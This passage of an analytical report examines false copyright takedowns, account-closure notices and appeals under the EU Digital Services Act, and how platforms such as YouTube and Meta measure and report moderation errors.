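*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the best-known study of faulty takedown requests, though its data are now old. It examined a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million that companies had shared with a public archive over six months in 2013. Almost all were automated requests to Google Search. In about 4%, the accused page clearly did not contain the work claimed, which would amount to roughly 4.5 million requests in the full set. About 28% raised other doubts, for example because the sender had not properly identified the material or the use might have been fair.

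The study also examined requests to Google's image search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses. About 70% of these were questionable. One prolific sender accounted for much of that, but without her requests the share was still more than a third.

In 2025, YouTube's staff judged that more than 6% of the removal requests sent through its web form were probably lies about ownership. That rate was more than 10 times the rate for YouTube's other removal tools, which are open to fewer people. The form led to about 2.7 million removals that year, so YouTube must have rejected more than 160,000 requests for this reason. The 6% includes only the lies that staff caught, not honest mistakes or disagreements about fair use, so it doesn't show that notices have improved since 2013.

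Google Search received more than 5 billion removal requests in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, compared with 250,000 notices in a year 15 years earlier. Many of the requests concerned pages that had never appeared in Google's results. Those errors harm nobody directly, but they make it harder to find the requests that a person should review.

### The weak penalty for a false notice

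Section 512(f) imposes liability for the resulting damage on anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material is infringing. Uploaders, copyright owners and platforms can all sue under it, but it is difficult to prove that a misrepresentation was made knowingly.

The leading case began in 2007, when Universal Music had YouTube remove a 29-second home video of Stephanie Lenz's toddler dancing to a Prince song. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a takedown notice. But it also ruled that senders are not liable if they honestly believed the video was infringing, even if that belief was unreasonable. The two sides settled after about a decade.

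This standard protects careless senders, and it may reward them for not looking closely, since it is harder to prove that someone knew a notice was false if they never learned the facts. Minor lost because he admitted he knew his notices were false. The legal commentary *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases* calls the requirement to prove knowledge "typically insurmountable" and treats his admissions as the exception.

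Money is another obstacle. EFF (2019) points out that copyright owners can claim fixed damages without proving a loss, while victims of false notices have to prove how much each one cost them. A creator who lost $400 in advertising income has little reason to spend thousands on a lawyer. Companies do sometimes pay, and Google warns senders on its web form about one that paid more than $100,000 in costs and legal fees after it targeted material protected by fair use. Platforms had almost never sued senders of false notices before YouTube sued Brady.

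The standard is high because, if every honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit, a photographer might be afraid to report a website that had copied her pictures. A fairer rule would punish senders who ignored obvious facts and set a modest minimum payment, such as $1,000 for each false notice, so that victims would not have to prove small losses.

### Repeat infringers and Cox v. Sony

To keep the safe harbour, a platform must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute doesn't set a number of strikes or define a repeat infringer. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the term can include people whom no court has found to have infringed. Platforms therefore have a reason to count accusations, which is why three false notices can close a YouTube channel before anyone has proved infringement.

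Over two years, the American internet provider Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices about its customers and cut off only 32 of those customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other music companies sued, and a jury awarded them $1 billion.

On 25 March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Cox, holding that a company is liable for contributing to its customers' infringement only if it intended the infringement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a claimant can show intent by proving that the company encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough.

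Sony objected that this would make the safe harbour pointless because companies would no longer need its protection. The Court answered that the DMCA gives companies defences and does not itself make them liable for serving known infringers, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026). Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result.

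The ruling gives American platforms more freedom to ignore doubtful accusations, but it doesn't require them to use it. YouTube is also more exposed to liability than Cox was, because it stores and displays the videos and earns money from advertising beside them. A company can be liable for infringement that it profits from and could control, and the Court did not consider that kind of liability. YouTube would therefore take a risk if it gave up the safe harbour. It would be much safer for YouTube to wait for some evidence that a claimant is genuine before counting a strike.

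### The case for automation

Unauthorised uploads are a serious problem that rightsholders can't solve by hand. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes uploads from July 2024 to May 2025 that drew more than 250 million views in total. Over 200,000 people watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* on YouTube around the time it reached cinemas. If a studio has to find each copy and write a notice, most of the audience may have seen the film before YouTube removes the copy.

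Automation also produces a better result than removal in many ordinary cases. A music company that finds its song in a wedding video can use Content ID to earn some money from the video and leave it up, instead of sending a notice that would take the video down and give the couple a strike. YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $12 billion through Content ID by December 2024.

In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of the claims that rightsholders made by hand and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The comparison is a little unfair to people, who mainly claim videos the software missed, which are probably harder cases. Still, the higher dispute rate is a reason to doubt that more manual claims would mean fewer wrong ones.

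Limited access to Content ID protects uploaders from frauds like MediaMuv, but also excludes many honest musicians. In their audit, Bechtold and colleagues attribute much of the gap between major and independent labels to YouTube's access policies. Opening the system to everyone would help those musicians, but it would also help false claimants like Christopher Brady. It would be safer to let small rightsholders search for copies of their work while requiring more proof before they could block a video or take its income.

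### Making false claims harder

Checking senders' identities would have stopped Minor, whose email accounts had no connection with Bungie, and the men who posed as Elon Musk. It would also have made it harder for Brady to use 15 names. It would not have stopped MediaMuv, because a real company with real owners can still lie about who wrote a song. For large claims on income, YouTube or the intermediary should contact the artist through an independent address. Under section 512, a platform can't delay every notice for weeks while it checks, but it can process notices from verified senders quickly and examine those from unknown senders more closely.

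**Deposits and penalties.** Claimants could put down a deposit and lose it if their claim proved to be a lie. Suppose each of Brady's notices had a 10% chance of bringing in $150 and a 50% chance of losing him the deposit. The expected ransom per notice would be $15, so any deposit above $30 would make the scheme lose money on average. Deposits would suit Content ID, where YouTube sets the terms of access. They would work less well for takedown notices, because the law lets any copyright owner send one without paying, and a platform that ignored a valid notice for lack of a deposit could lose the safe harbour. Deposits would also burden poor artists most. YouTube already closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for attempted abuse of its copyright tools, but this is a mild penalty for someone who can open another account.

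YouTube holds a video's income during a dispute and pays it to the winner. If the uploader disputes the claim within five days, YouTube holds all income from the first day of the claim; otherwise, it holds only income from the date of the dispute onward. A creator who earns $100 a day and disputes on the eleventh day can therefore win and still lose the $1,000 earned in the first ten days. Holding all income from the start of the claim, no matter when the uploader disputes it, would prevent this loss unless YouTube had already paid the claimant.

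Escrow that begins only with a dispute doesn't help when nobody disputes a claim. YouTube could also hold every new claimant's income for a fixed time. MediaMuv took in roughly $490,000 a month on average, so a six-month delay would have left about $2.9 million for the artists when the fraud came to light, nearly as much as the restitution order. Honest new labels would also have to wait six months for their first payment, which could be hard on small labels.

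**Limits on new claimants.** The men Google sued targeted an average of 1,800 web addresses from each account. If each new account could report only 50 before a person reviewed the account, they would have needed 2,340 accounts instead of 65. A limit of 10 would have stopped Minor's first account long before he reached 96 notices. But a limit could also delay a studio in a real emergency, such as a film leaking to hundreds of channels the night before its release, so the studio would need a quick way to prove its identity and lift the limit.

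YouTube could reduce what false claimants gain, without having to identify them, by removing the video at once but adding the strike only after the uploader has had time to send a counter-notice and the claimant has had time to sue. Brady could demand money because the strikes took effect immediately and brought his victims closer to losing their channels. A real pirate might use the extra weeks to upload more films, but YouTube could restrict a channel's uploads, without closing it, when several notices have gone unanswered.

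## Explaining the decision and hearing the appeal

A YouTuber who receives a copyright takedown notice can find out who complained and which work they allegedly copied. People who lose an account under a platform's own rules often learn much less. In November 2025, YouTube told Enderman, the creator who lost his channels over a supposed link to a Japanese one, that his main channel "wasn't following our policy on Terms of Service". YouTube's terms cover dozens of subjects, so he could not tell from the notice what he was accused of. Sportskeeda's *YouTube falsely terminating creators' channels controversy* quotes the notice, which gave him until 4 November to appeal, the day after he posted his video about the closure, although YouTube normally allows a year.

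### What a usable notice contains

A notice is usable if the person who receives it can work out what happened and how to respond. That takes five pieces of information:

| Information | Why the user needs it |
|---|---|
| The post, file or linked account | Nobody can explain an item they can't identify |
| The specific rule | The same photograph needs a different defence against a nudity rule than against a fraud rule |
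| Whether software decided | The user learns whether anyone has already considered the context |
| The consequences | The user may have only days to save files or warn customers |
| How to appeal, and by when | A user who misses the deadline may lose the account for good |

If a platform closes a dress shop's account for "fraud", the owner can only reply that she isn't a fraudster. Suppose the platform also tells her that software flagged an advertisement from 3 May because its price didn't match the one on her website, and that no employee has looked at it yet. She can check the advertisement, see that her sale had ended that morning, and send a screenshot.

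A vague notice is hardest on people who have posted a lot. A creator with 800 videos who doesn't know which one broke the rules has to defend all 800 in one appeal. According to Creator Handbook, YouTube promised "more specific policy descriptions and timestamps" in its November 2025 statement. A timestamp would help a lot when the problem is a few seconds of a long video.

A wrong explanation can be as useless as a vague one. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that when Meta blamed frequent posting for the No Kings suspension in October 2026, the group answered that it had posted "only a handful of times" in the previous 24 hours. No Kings could dispute that claim from its own records, but to answer Meta's later claim about an AI tool, it would have had to find out who, if anyone, was running the tool.

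### The EU's rule on reasons

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, makes most of this information compulsory. Article 17 requires hosting services, which include social networks and cloud storage, to give a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when they remove or demote content, restrict payments, or suspend or close an account because of content the user provided.

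*Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) sets out the minimum that an explanation must contain. The company must always state what it has restricted, which facts it relied on, which law or rule the material broke and why, and how the user can challenge the decision. Where relevant, it must also state how long the restriction lasts, in which countries it applies and whether the company used software. It must name the complainant only if the user can't mount a defence without the name. For example, someone accused of infringing a trademark needs to know who claims to own it, but it rarely matters who reported a suspected abuse image.

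Software may generate these statements, and on large platforms it usually will. Online platforms must also send them to a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Users in Germany describe notices that fall well short of this. In May 2026, Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had closed the Instagram accounts of his podcast and his equipment rental business, which were linked to a Facebook account Meta had already taken down. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026), he says Meta's email gave no concrete reason. Meta replied that it provides reasons as the DSA requires. If his description is accurate, the email did not meet Article 17, because it named neither the facts nor the rule behind the decision.

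### An appeal from start to finish

Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to complain to the platform itself. The platform must make complaining easy and handle each complaint in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The platform may not leave these decisions solely to software, and qualified staff must supervise them.

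Unlike Article 17, Article 20 applies only to online platforms, which spread users' material to the public. A parent in the EU who lost a private cloud storage account over a medical photograph could therefore demand reasons but might have no right to appeal under the DSA.

Users can appeal only if they can reach the appeal process. The owner of a terminated YouTube channel can still sign in to YouTube Studio, the site's control panel for creators, to read the reason and appeal. People who can't do this can use a separate form. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Community Guidelines strike or video removal*, a creator who deletes a video that received a strike keeps the strike and can no longer appeal it.

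A Meta user told the Oversight Board that the company had withdrawn a false accusation of child sexual exploitation and restored their Facebook account, but left the linked Instagram account disabled. Instagram offered them no way to appeal. They paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes human support, and its staff told them to submit an appeal themselves.

Easy access also makes it easier for a hijacker to pose as the owner. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. A platform can reduce this risk by asking for proof that a hijacker is unlikely to have, and by sending an alert to the owner's older contact addresses a few days before it hands over the account.

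Users who appeal need to be able to add facts the platform didn't have. When Soza Martínez followed the link to object, he saw a message that Meta was checking his documents, although he hadn't sent any. Another user told the Oversight Board that Meta had closed her 15-year-old Instagram account over copyright complaints. The rightsholder later withdrew the complaints, but the user could not get Meta to reopen the case. YouTube reviews only one appeal for each termination, so a creator who finds better evidence later can't use it in a second appeal. Google allows only two appeals for child abuse accusations.

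The appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision and does not see it before forming an opinion. If a platform runs the same model on the same post again, it will mostly get the same answer. Article 20 prevents a platform from relying on that answer alone, but having a person approve the model's decisions without examining them might satisfy its wording.

Reviewers also need a deadline. The DSA requires a timely decision but doesn't set a number of days, and YouTube shows creators only an expected review time. A deadline works best if missing it has a consequence, as in Content ID, where a claim lapses if the claimant doesn't answer a dispute within 30 days. Similarly, a platform could lift restrictions that are less dangerous to lift, such as a block on posting, if the reviewer misses the deadline.

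A successful appeal should give the user back everything they lost, including files, followers and income. YouTube can withhold a terminated channel's unpaid earnings and refund advertisers, so after a successful appeal it may need to pay the creator as well as restore the channel. Platforms cannot restore some losses. PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform in Hamburg, told Ströbele Romero that festivals began to doubt its stability after Meta took down its Instagram page, and that some stopped replying.

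The platform must also remove the strike, reopen linked accounts and correct whatever misled its software, or it may punish the same person again. The Next Web describes an influencer whose account Meta restored, banned again days later over copyright and then restored once more. A simple safeguard would be to record that a human reviewer had cleared the account and require new evidence before software could act against it again.

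### The YouTube appeals of November 2025

In early November 2025, several YouTube creators posted screenshots of appeals that YouTube had rejected within two to five minutes. On 8 November, YouTube's support account told a creator whose appeal had been pending since 1 October that "appeals are manually reviewed so it can take time to get a response" (PPC Land). Another creator objected that nobody could check a 45-minute video in three minutes.

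A fast rejection doesn't prove that software made the decision, though the creators had good reason to suspect it. A human reviewer can recognise that a channel has uploaded 300 near-identical clips without watching a whole video, and may need only one scene to confirm a violation. But one creator waited five weeks while another got an answer in two minutes, which wouldn't happen if every appeal joined the same queue. YouTube must have sorted the appeals somehow, probably with software, and may then have had people decide them.

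YouTube's help pages state that a person reviews each appeal against a content decision (YouTube). The company has not published how much time reviewers spend on an appeal or what they see. PiunikaWeb's *YouTube admits using AI to handle creator appeals and customer support* (2025) describes a complaint that an automation tool, Sprinklr Care, was managing the support account's replies. Even if the tool managed those replies, people could still have decided the appeals.

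When YouTube rechecked hundreds of complaints that month, it reversed only a handful of terminations. Those it upheld included channels that mass-uploaded automatically generated videos or copied other creators' work with minimal edits (PPC Land). This is evidence that many of the people complaining had broken the rules. However, YouTube was checking its own decisions, and it didn't publish the exact numbers or the cases.

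The check also doesn't show whether anyone had read the original appeals. Suppose 980 of 1,000 appeals come from real spammers. Software that rejected all 1,000 without considering them would be right 98% of the time but wrong about all 20 innocent creators. The few terminations that YouTube reversed are the most important ones for judging the appeals process. If those creators had already appealed and lost, the process had missed mistakes that YouTube recognised when it looked again.

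According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored*, YouTube restored some channels after their owners drew attention on X, including the film analysis channel Final Verdict and the true crime channel The Dark Archive. Publicity didn't always help for long. YouTube told one creator through its support account that it had reinstated his channel, then told him hours later that the channel would stay closed because the team had "checked this again". YouTube may well have been right to check again, but it should have finished checking before telling him.

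### Meta's appeals in 2026

Meta has said that people will keep a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. It didn't answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether it guarantees human oversight of these appeals, and how an appeal can work if the system that closed the account also decides the appeal.

Camille Hanson appealed after Meta flagged the accounts of her English-teaching business in March. A week later Meta rejected the appeal and added, "You cannot request another review of this decision." The Next Web describes the rejection as automated. She and her husband run the business from Portugal, where the DSA forbids purely automated decisions on such complaints. But she could not have told from that reply whether a person had been involved.

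Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. She sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until The New York Times intervened. If the hackers had posted illegal material, a reviewer who looked only at the posts would have correctly found a violation and upheld the ban. Her appeal depended on who had posted the material, so the reviewer needed the accounts' sign-in history.

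On 24 September, Meta closed three accounts belonging to Jasmine Ault of Toronto, including a 20-year-old Facebook account and an Instagram account for her dog. Five days later, she had reached only chatbots, which could not solve the problem, according to The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026). Meta had not responded to the news agency by then either, so it is unclear whether Ault had broken a rule. Even people who break a rule should be able to find out which one, but the DSA does not protect Ault in Canada.

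By contrast, Meta restored No Kings' account after about 90 minutes, and a spokesman apologised publicly the same evening. He called the suspension an error, but suspicion remained. The campaign group Common Cause accused Meta of corporate censorship. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had been in touch about No Kings, and the company didn't answer that question. There is no evidence that they had. Still, Meta changed its explanation within a day, which makes an honest mistake look worse.

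When a platform restores an account after a journalist calls, the journalist has usually supplied no new evidence. Rodney, for example, had already sent her documents. The call mainly gets the case to someone with the time and authority to review it properly. These restorations show that the platform could have corrected the mistake earlier, although a company may sometimes restore an account just to end bad publicity.

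Accounts restored after press coverage can't be used to estimate how often mistakes happen. Suppose 1,000 banned users write to a newspaper, which picks the five most convincing cases, and the platform restores all five. That would happen whether 10 or 900 of the 1,000 had been banned by mistake.

### Outside dispute bodies

Article 21 of the DSA lets users in the EU take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must engage in good faith and pay the fees if it loses. Users can also go to court, or ask an organisation to exercise their rights for them, as a recital in the final text from the Council of the EU (2022) explains. An organisation could help people who are too ashamed or too busy to fight a platform alone.

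Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes how this works in the most detail. The centre covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, and users pay nothing. It received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible. Its decisions took 65 days on average.

To decide a case, the centre asks the platform for the material in dispute. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision, which means that the user wins without anyone having reviewed the case. It made 7,378 of these, or 72% of all its decisions:

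| Dispute | Decided after review | Platform's decision overturned | Default decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed posts | nearly 600 | 52% | about 1,200 |
| Posts left online | more than 2,100 | 63% | about 1,100 |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% | about 5,000 |

The centre didn't publish an exact number of default decisions about accounts. The 5,000 is roughly what remains after subtracting the decisions about posts.

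The system works worst for people who have lost their accounts. Meta sent the centre the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible account disputes, or about 2%. Platforms sometimes said they could not find the content, or sent something else, such as the text of the user's profile. In some cases the reason may be innocent, because the centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, and no such post exists if the platform closed the account over sign-in patterns or a linked account. The platform could then send evidence of those instead. If a platform can't find any evidence for a closure, it is hard to see how it could have reviewed the user's internal appeal properly.

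The 35% figure is weak evidence of how often platforms wrongly suspend accounts, because the platforms influenced which cases the centre could review. It does suggest the centre doesn't simply side with users. In one case, the centre agreed with TikTok's suspension of a Dutch user who had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy. TikTok removed a strike after the centre found that a Romanian user's post was not hate speech, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after he complained. But the centre does not get consistent information about what platforms do with its decisions. Three civil society groups brought disputes over hateful posts that platforms had left online. The centre sent the platforms more than 1,000 decisions in these cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out.

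YouTube's compliance is also uncertain. The company began sending material to the centre only after October 2025. The creator of Chase Car, a channel about electric vehicles, wrote on Reddit that a certified dispute body had found the channel's termination "was not rightful". Search Engine Journal reports that YouTube had not acted on the ruling as of the creator's latest update.

Many users never get this far, because platforms do little to tell them that dispute bodies exist. In its earlier report, Appeals Centre Europe called the bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". TikTok promised to improve its signposting by the end of 2025, but did not answer when the centre asked that December about the changes.

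The centre also excludes disputes about child sexual abuse material, hacked accounts, impersonation and copyright, so it could not have heard a case like Rodney's or those of the two fathers, even in the EU. It can hear disputes over fraud, so the Hansons may have been eligible, but judging by Meta's record, they would probably have won by default and still not got their accounts back.

### Whether explanations help spammers

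Platforms have a good reason not to explain everything. If a company tells a spammer that it closed his account for posting a link 50 times in an hour, he will stay just under that limit with his next account. Under Article 17 of the DSA, companies therefore don't have to give reasons for removing "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Husovec notes that this exception is narrow and usually wouldn't cover war propaganda, for example, because it isn't commercial.

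Because the platform decides who is a spammer, one that wrongly classifies a channel as commercial spam could also conclude that it owes the owner no reasons, which would make its mistake harder to discover. Many of the creators who complained in November 2025 had lost their channels for spam, and an innocent person in that position needs an explanation as much as anyone.

A platform can solve most of this by explaining what the user did wrong without revealing how it found out. A spammer already knows which videos he uploaded, so he learns little if YouTube names one and the rule it broke. The detection signals and thresholds would be much more useful to him, and the platform can keep those secret. This is harder when the detection signal is also the alleged violation, as when a platform terminates an account for being linked to another one. In that case, the platform should at least name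 the other account.

Easy appeals are also open to abuse, since spammers can submit them in bulk and hope that a reviewer makes a mistake. If they appealed against a million correct closures and reviewers wrongly reversed 1%, 10,000 spam channels would return. The workload looks manageable, at least for YouTube. If the owners of all 12 million channels closed in 2025 had appealed, and each appeal had taken five minutes, YouTube would have needed about 460 reviewers on duty each day, each spending six hours on appeals. Facebook could not review appeals this way for its billions of fake accounts.

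A small obstacle can discourage bulk appeals without stopping ordinary users. A five-minute identity check is a minor nuisance for someone with one account, but would take a spammer with 10,000 accounts more than 800 hours. However, spammers can automate some checks, and activists who post anonymously may be afraid to identify themselves, so platforms should offer more than one kind of proof. Platforms can also reserve the most thorough appeals for the most serious penalties. Husovec partly agrees that closing an account calls for stronger procedures than labelling a post.

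When a platform can't reveal its evidence to the user, it could show the evidence in confidence to an outside dispute body. The body could check whether two accounts shared an owner, for instance, and tell the user only the result. Spammers would learn nothing about the detection system, and an innocent user would get a decision from someone who had seen the evidence.

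## Measuring how often the system is wrong

Appeals correct individual mistakes, but they are a poor way to count them, because most people who lose a post never appeal. Platforms publish three kinds of figures about their errors, and the same performance can look excellent or alarming depending on which one they choose:

| Figure | Calculation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of all content | Wrong removals ÷ everything posted | The risk to an average post |
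| Precision | Correct removals ÷ all removals | How far to trust a removal |
| Overturn rate | Successful appeals ÷ appeals decided | How often people who appeal win |

### One in a thousand and one in ten

Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. It also reported that its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. These figures are compatible because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. If people publish 100,000 posts and Meta removes 1,000 of them, 100 by mistake, it has wrongly removed 0.1% of all posts and its precision is 90%.

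The 0.1% depends heavily on how much harmless material people post. If they posted twice as much and Meta left all the extra material up, the percentage would halve, but the same 100 people would still have lost a post. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is more useful to someone whose post has been removed. According to Meta, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about nine in 100 removals on Facebook and eight in 100 on Instagram were wrong. Instagram had improved substantially since the third quarter of 2025, when up to 13 in 100 removals were wrong.

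According to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. These numbers fit the percentages. If 10% of Facebook's removals were wrong, 36.5 million mistakes imply about 365 million removals, which is plausible because Facebook removed 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter, according to Engadget. At 13%, Instagram's mistakes imply about 125 million removals. The two counts total 52.7 million, or about 570,000 wrong removals a day. That total is about 0.05% of 100 billion posts, and Meta says people posted hundreds of billions. This arithmetic can't confirm the exact counts, but they are the right size.

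### How Meta estimates precision

Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company takes samples of content it has acted on and has people label each item as violating or innocent. Two people may label the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. The share they label as violating is the estimated precision. Because another sample would give a slightly different result, Meta's method calls for a range. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin is:

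margin ≈ 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

At a precision of 91%, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 items and 0.6 for a sample of 10,000. Meta's 2026 summary gives neither a range nor a sample size, so readers can't tell whether a change from 90% to 91% is a real improvement.

A larger sample would not help if the labellers repeated the system's mistakes. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) that the people who measure moderation share a rulebook, training and tools with the system. Suppose 90 of 1,000 sampled removals are wrong, but the labellers misread the rule in the same way as the system in 30 of them. They would find only 60 mistakes, and the platform would report a precision of 94% instead of 91%. Random labelling errors usually lower the estimate. If the labellers shared none of the system's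 mistakes but mislabelled 2% of items by accident, they would count about 106 mistakes instead of 90.

Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content (Meta). If it did the same for precision, it would need to check that the labelling model didn't have the same weaknesses as the models that remove posts.

Meta's measure covers most of its enforcement against content, but it counts items, not people or accounts, so it can't show how often Meta wrongly closes an account. It also gives every item the same weight, so a deleted joke counts as much as a news report removed on the eve of an election.

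The overall figure mostly reflects the rules that Meta enforces most often. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025), the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Suppose a platform removes 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 10 million posts as threats with 50% precision. Its overall precision would be about 94%, even though half of the posts it removed as threats were not threats.

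Meta recognises this problem when it counts false positives. It estimates precision separately for each policy area, calculates the number of mistakes in each, and adds up the results. If an area has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader category. This gives a better total, but an innocent person accused of making threats would learn more from the precision for the rule against threats.

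### Why overturn rates mislead

Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 90,000 of them wrongly. People appeal against 20% of the wrong removals and 2% of the correct ones. Reviewers restore 80% of the innocent posts they see and, by mistake, 5% of the violating ones:

| | Innocent posts | Violating posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 90,000 | 910,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Appealed | 18,000 | 18,200 | 36,200 |
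| Restored | 14,400 | 910 | 15,310 |

The platform overturns 42% of the removals that are appealed and restores 1.5% of everything it removes, but the true error rate is 9% of removals. A critic could therefore overstate the error rate by quoting the 42%, and the platform could understate it by quoting the 1.5%. Appeals corrected only 16% of the mistakes.

The overturn rate can change without any change in the number of wrong removals. If reviewers became stricter and restored half as many posts from each group, the rate would fall from 42% to 21%. The platform would look more accurate, but 7,200 more wrongly removed posts would stay offline. If the platform instead hid the appeal button and half as many people from each group appealed, the overturn rate would stay at 42%, but restorations would fall to 0.8% of removals.

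In the first half of 2025, people in the EU appealed less than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated decisions, but 71% of the appeals Google closed in that period succeeded, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). Across all platforms, users won 30% of 165 million appeals in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This success rate is a good argument for letting people appeal, but it does not mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong.

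Appeals can still provide a minimum. If R is the number of reversals and e is the share of them that the platform should not have granted, then:

wrong removals ≥ (1 − e) × R

In the example, e is about 6%, so at least 14,400 removals, or 1.4% of the total, were wrong. This minimum holds no matter who chose to appeal, because unreported mistakes can only raise the true number. The platform's own appeal records would therefore be enough to prove that it had broken a promise to keep its error rate below 1%. It would also have broken a promise to stay below 5%, but the appeals couldn't prove that.

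For this test, Agarwal and colleagues require that the reversed decisions come from the same set of removals and that the second reviewer had the same evidence and applied the same standard. Their paper is theoretical, and they don't test any platform's records. In their example, a platform with a 3% error limit reverses 47,000 of a million removals. For the platform to have met its limit, more than 36% of those reversals would have to be mistakes.

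### Appeals against closed accounts

Facebook closed 108.7 million accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 97% of them automatically. The counts below come from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025):

| Reason for closure | Closed | Appeals | Restored | Restored as share of appeals | Restored as share of closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account integrity | 106.3 million | 2.84 million | 557,000 | 20% | 0.5% |
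| Fraud and deception | 320,000 | 118,000 | 43,000 | 36% | 13% |
| All other reasons | 2.1 million | 844,000 | 262,000 | 31% | 12% |
| Total | 108.7 million | 3.80 million | 862,000 | 23% | 0.8% |

Overall, Facebook restored fewer than one account for every 100 it closed. For fraud and other reasons outside the account integrity category, it restored about one for every eight. The overall rate is lower because most closures were for account integrity, and these were probably mostly fake accounts whose owners had little reason to appeal.

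The true error rate could be lower than the figure in the last column, because Meta notes that some restored accounts may have been closed in an earlier period. Some owners may also have supplied new evidence, such as proof of identity. But it is hard to attribute a rate this high to these factors alone, which is a good reason to examine fraud closures first.

People made 55,618 appeals against removals under Facebook's rules on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity, and Facebook restored 25,689 posts, or 46% of the number appealed. Meta's figures for child abuse material in EU messages imply that only 2.3% of appeals succeeded in 2024, but the Facebook category is broader and includes child nudity.

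Google's figures are harder to interpret. It upheld 525,731 decisions and reversed 40,727, or 7%, in a category that covers account closures and some complaints about advertisements. Google may make fewer mistakes than Facebook or be less willing to admit them.

### When many mistakes have one cause

The margin of error for a sample assumes that mistakes are independent of each other. In the last quarter of 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled Meta's false positives, so those extra mistakes were not independent. Meta did not say how long the bug lasted or how many people it affected.

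Facebook's reported mistakes averaged about 400,000 a day in the previous quarter. If each of roughly 4 million daily removals had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the number of mistakes would stay within about 1,200 of that average on most days, and chance could not plausibly add another 400,000.

Yet a quarterly average could hide such a jump almost completely. If the number of mistakes doubled for three days, the system would wrongly remove about 1.2 million more posts, but precision for the quarter would fall only from 90% to 89.7%. A sample of 1,000 removals from the whole quarter would contain only about 35 from those three days, too few for anyone to notice the problem.

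Errors may also affect a group of people who post the same kind of material, as when Discord banned thousands of users over harmless pictures. A platform should therefore publish both its average error rate and the rate on its worst day, and name the rule and countries involved.

### The DSA Transparency Database

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms submitted to the DSA's public database in the second half of 2025. The statements don't include the posts or identify the users, so outsiders can count decisions but can't check whether any were right.

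Even the database's record of how much platforms automate is doubtful in places. *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) examined 439 million statements and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. But *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram marked no decision in the database as fully automated, although their transparency reports described extensive fully automated moderation. Trujillo and colleagues found the same contradiction in the newer data, where X marked nearly all its decisions as free of automation even though it had supposedly made them on the day people posted the content.

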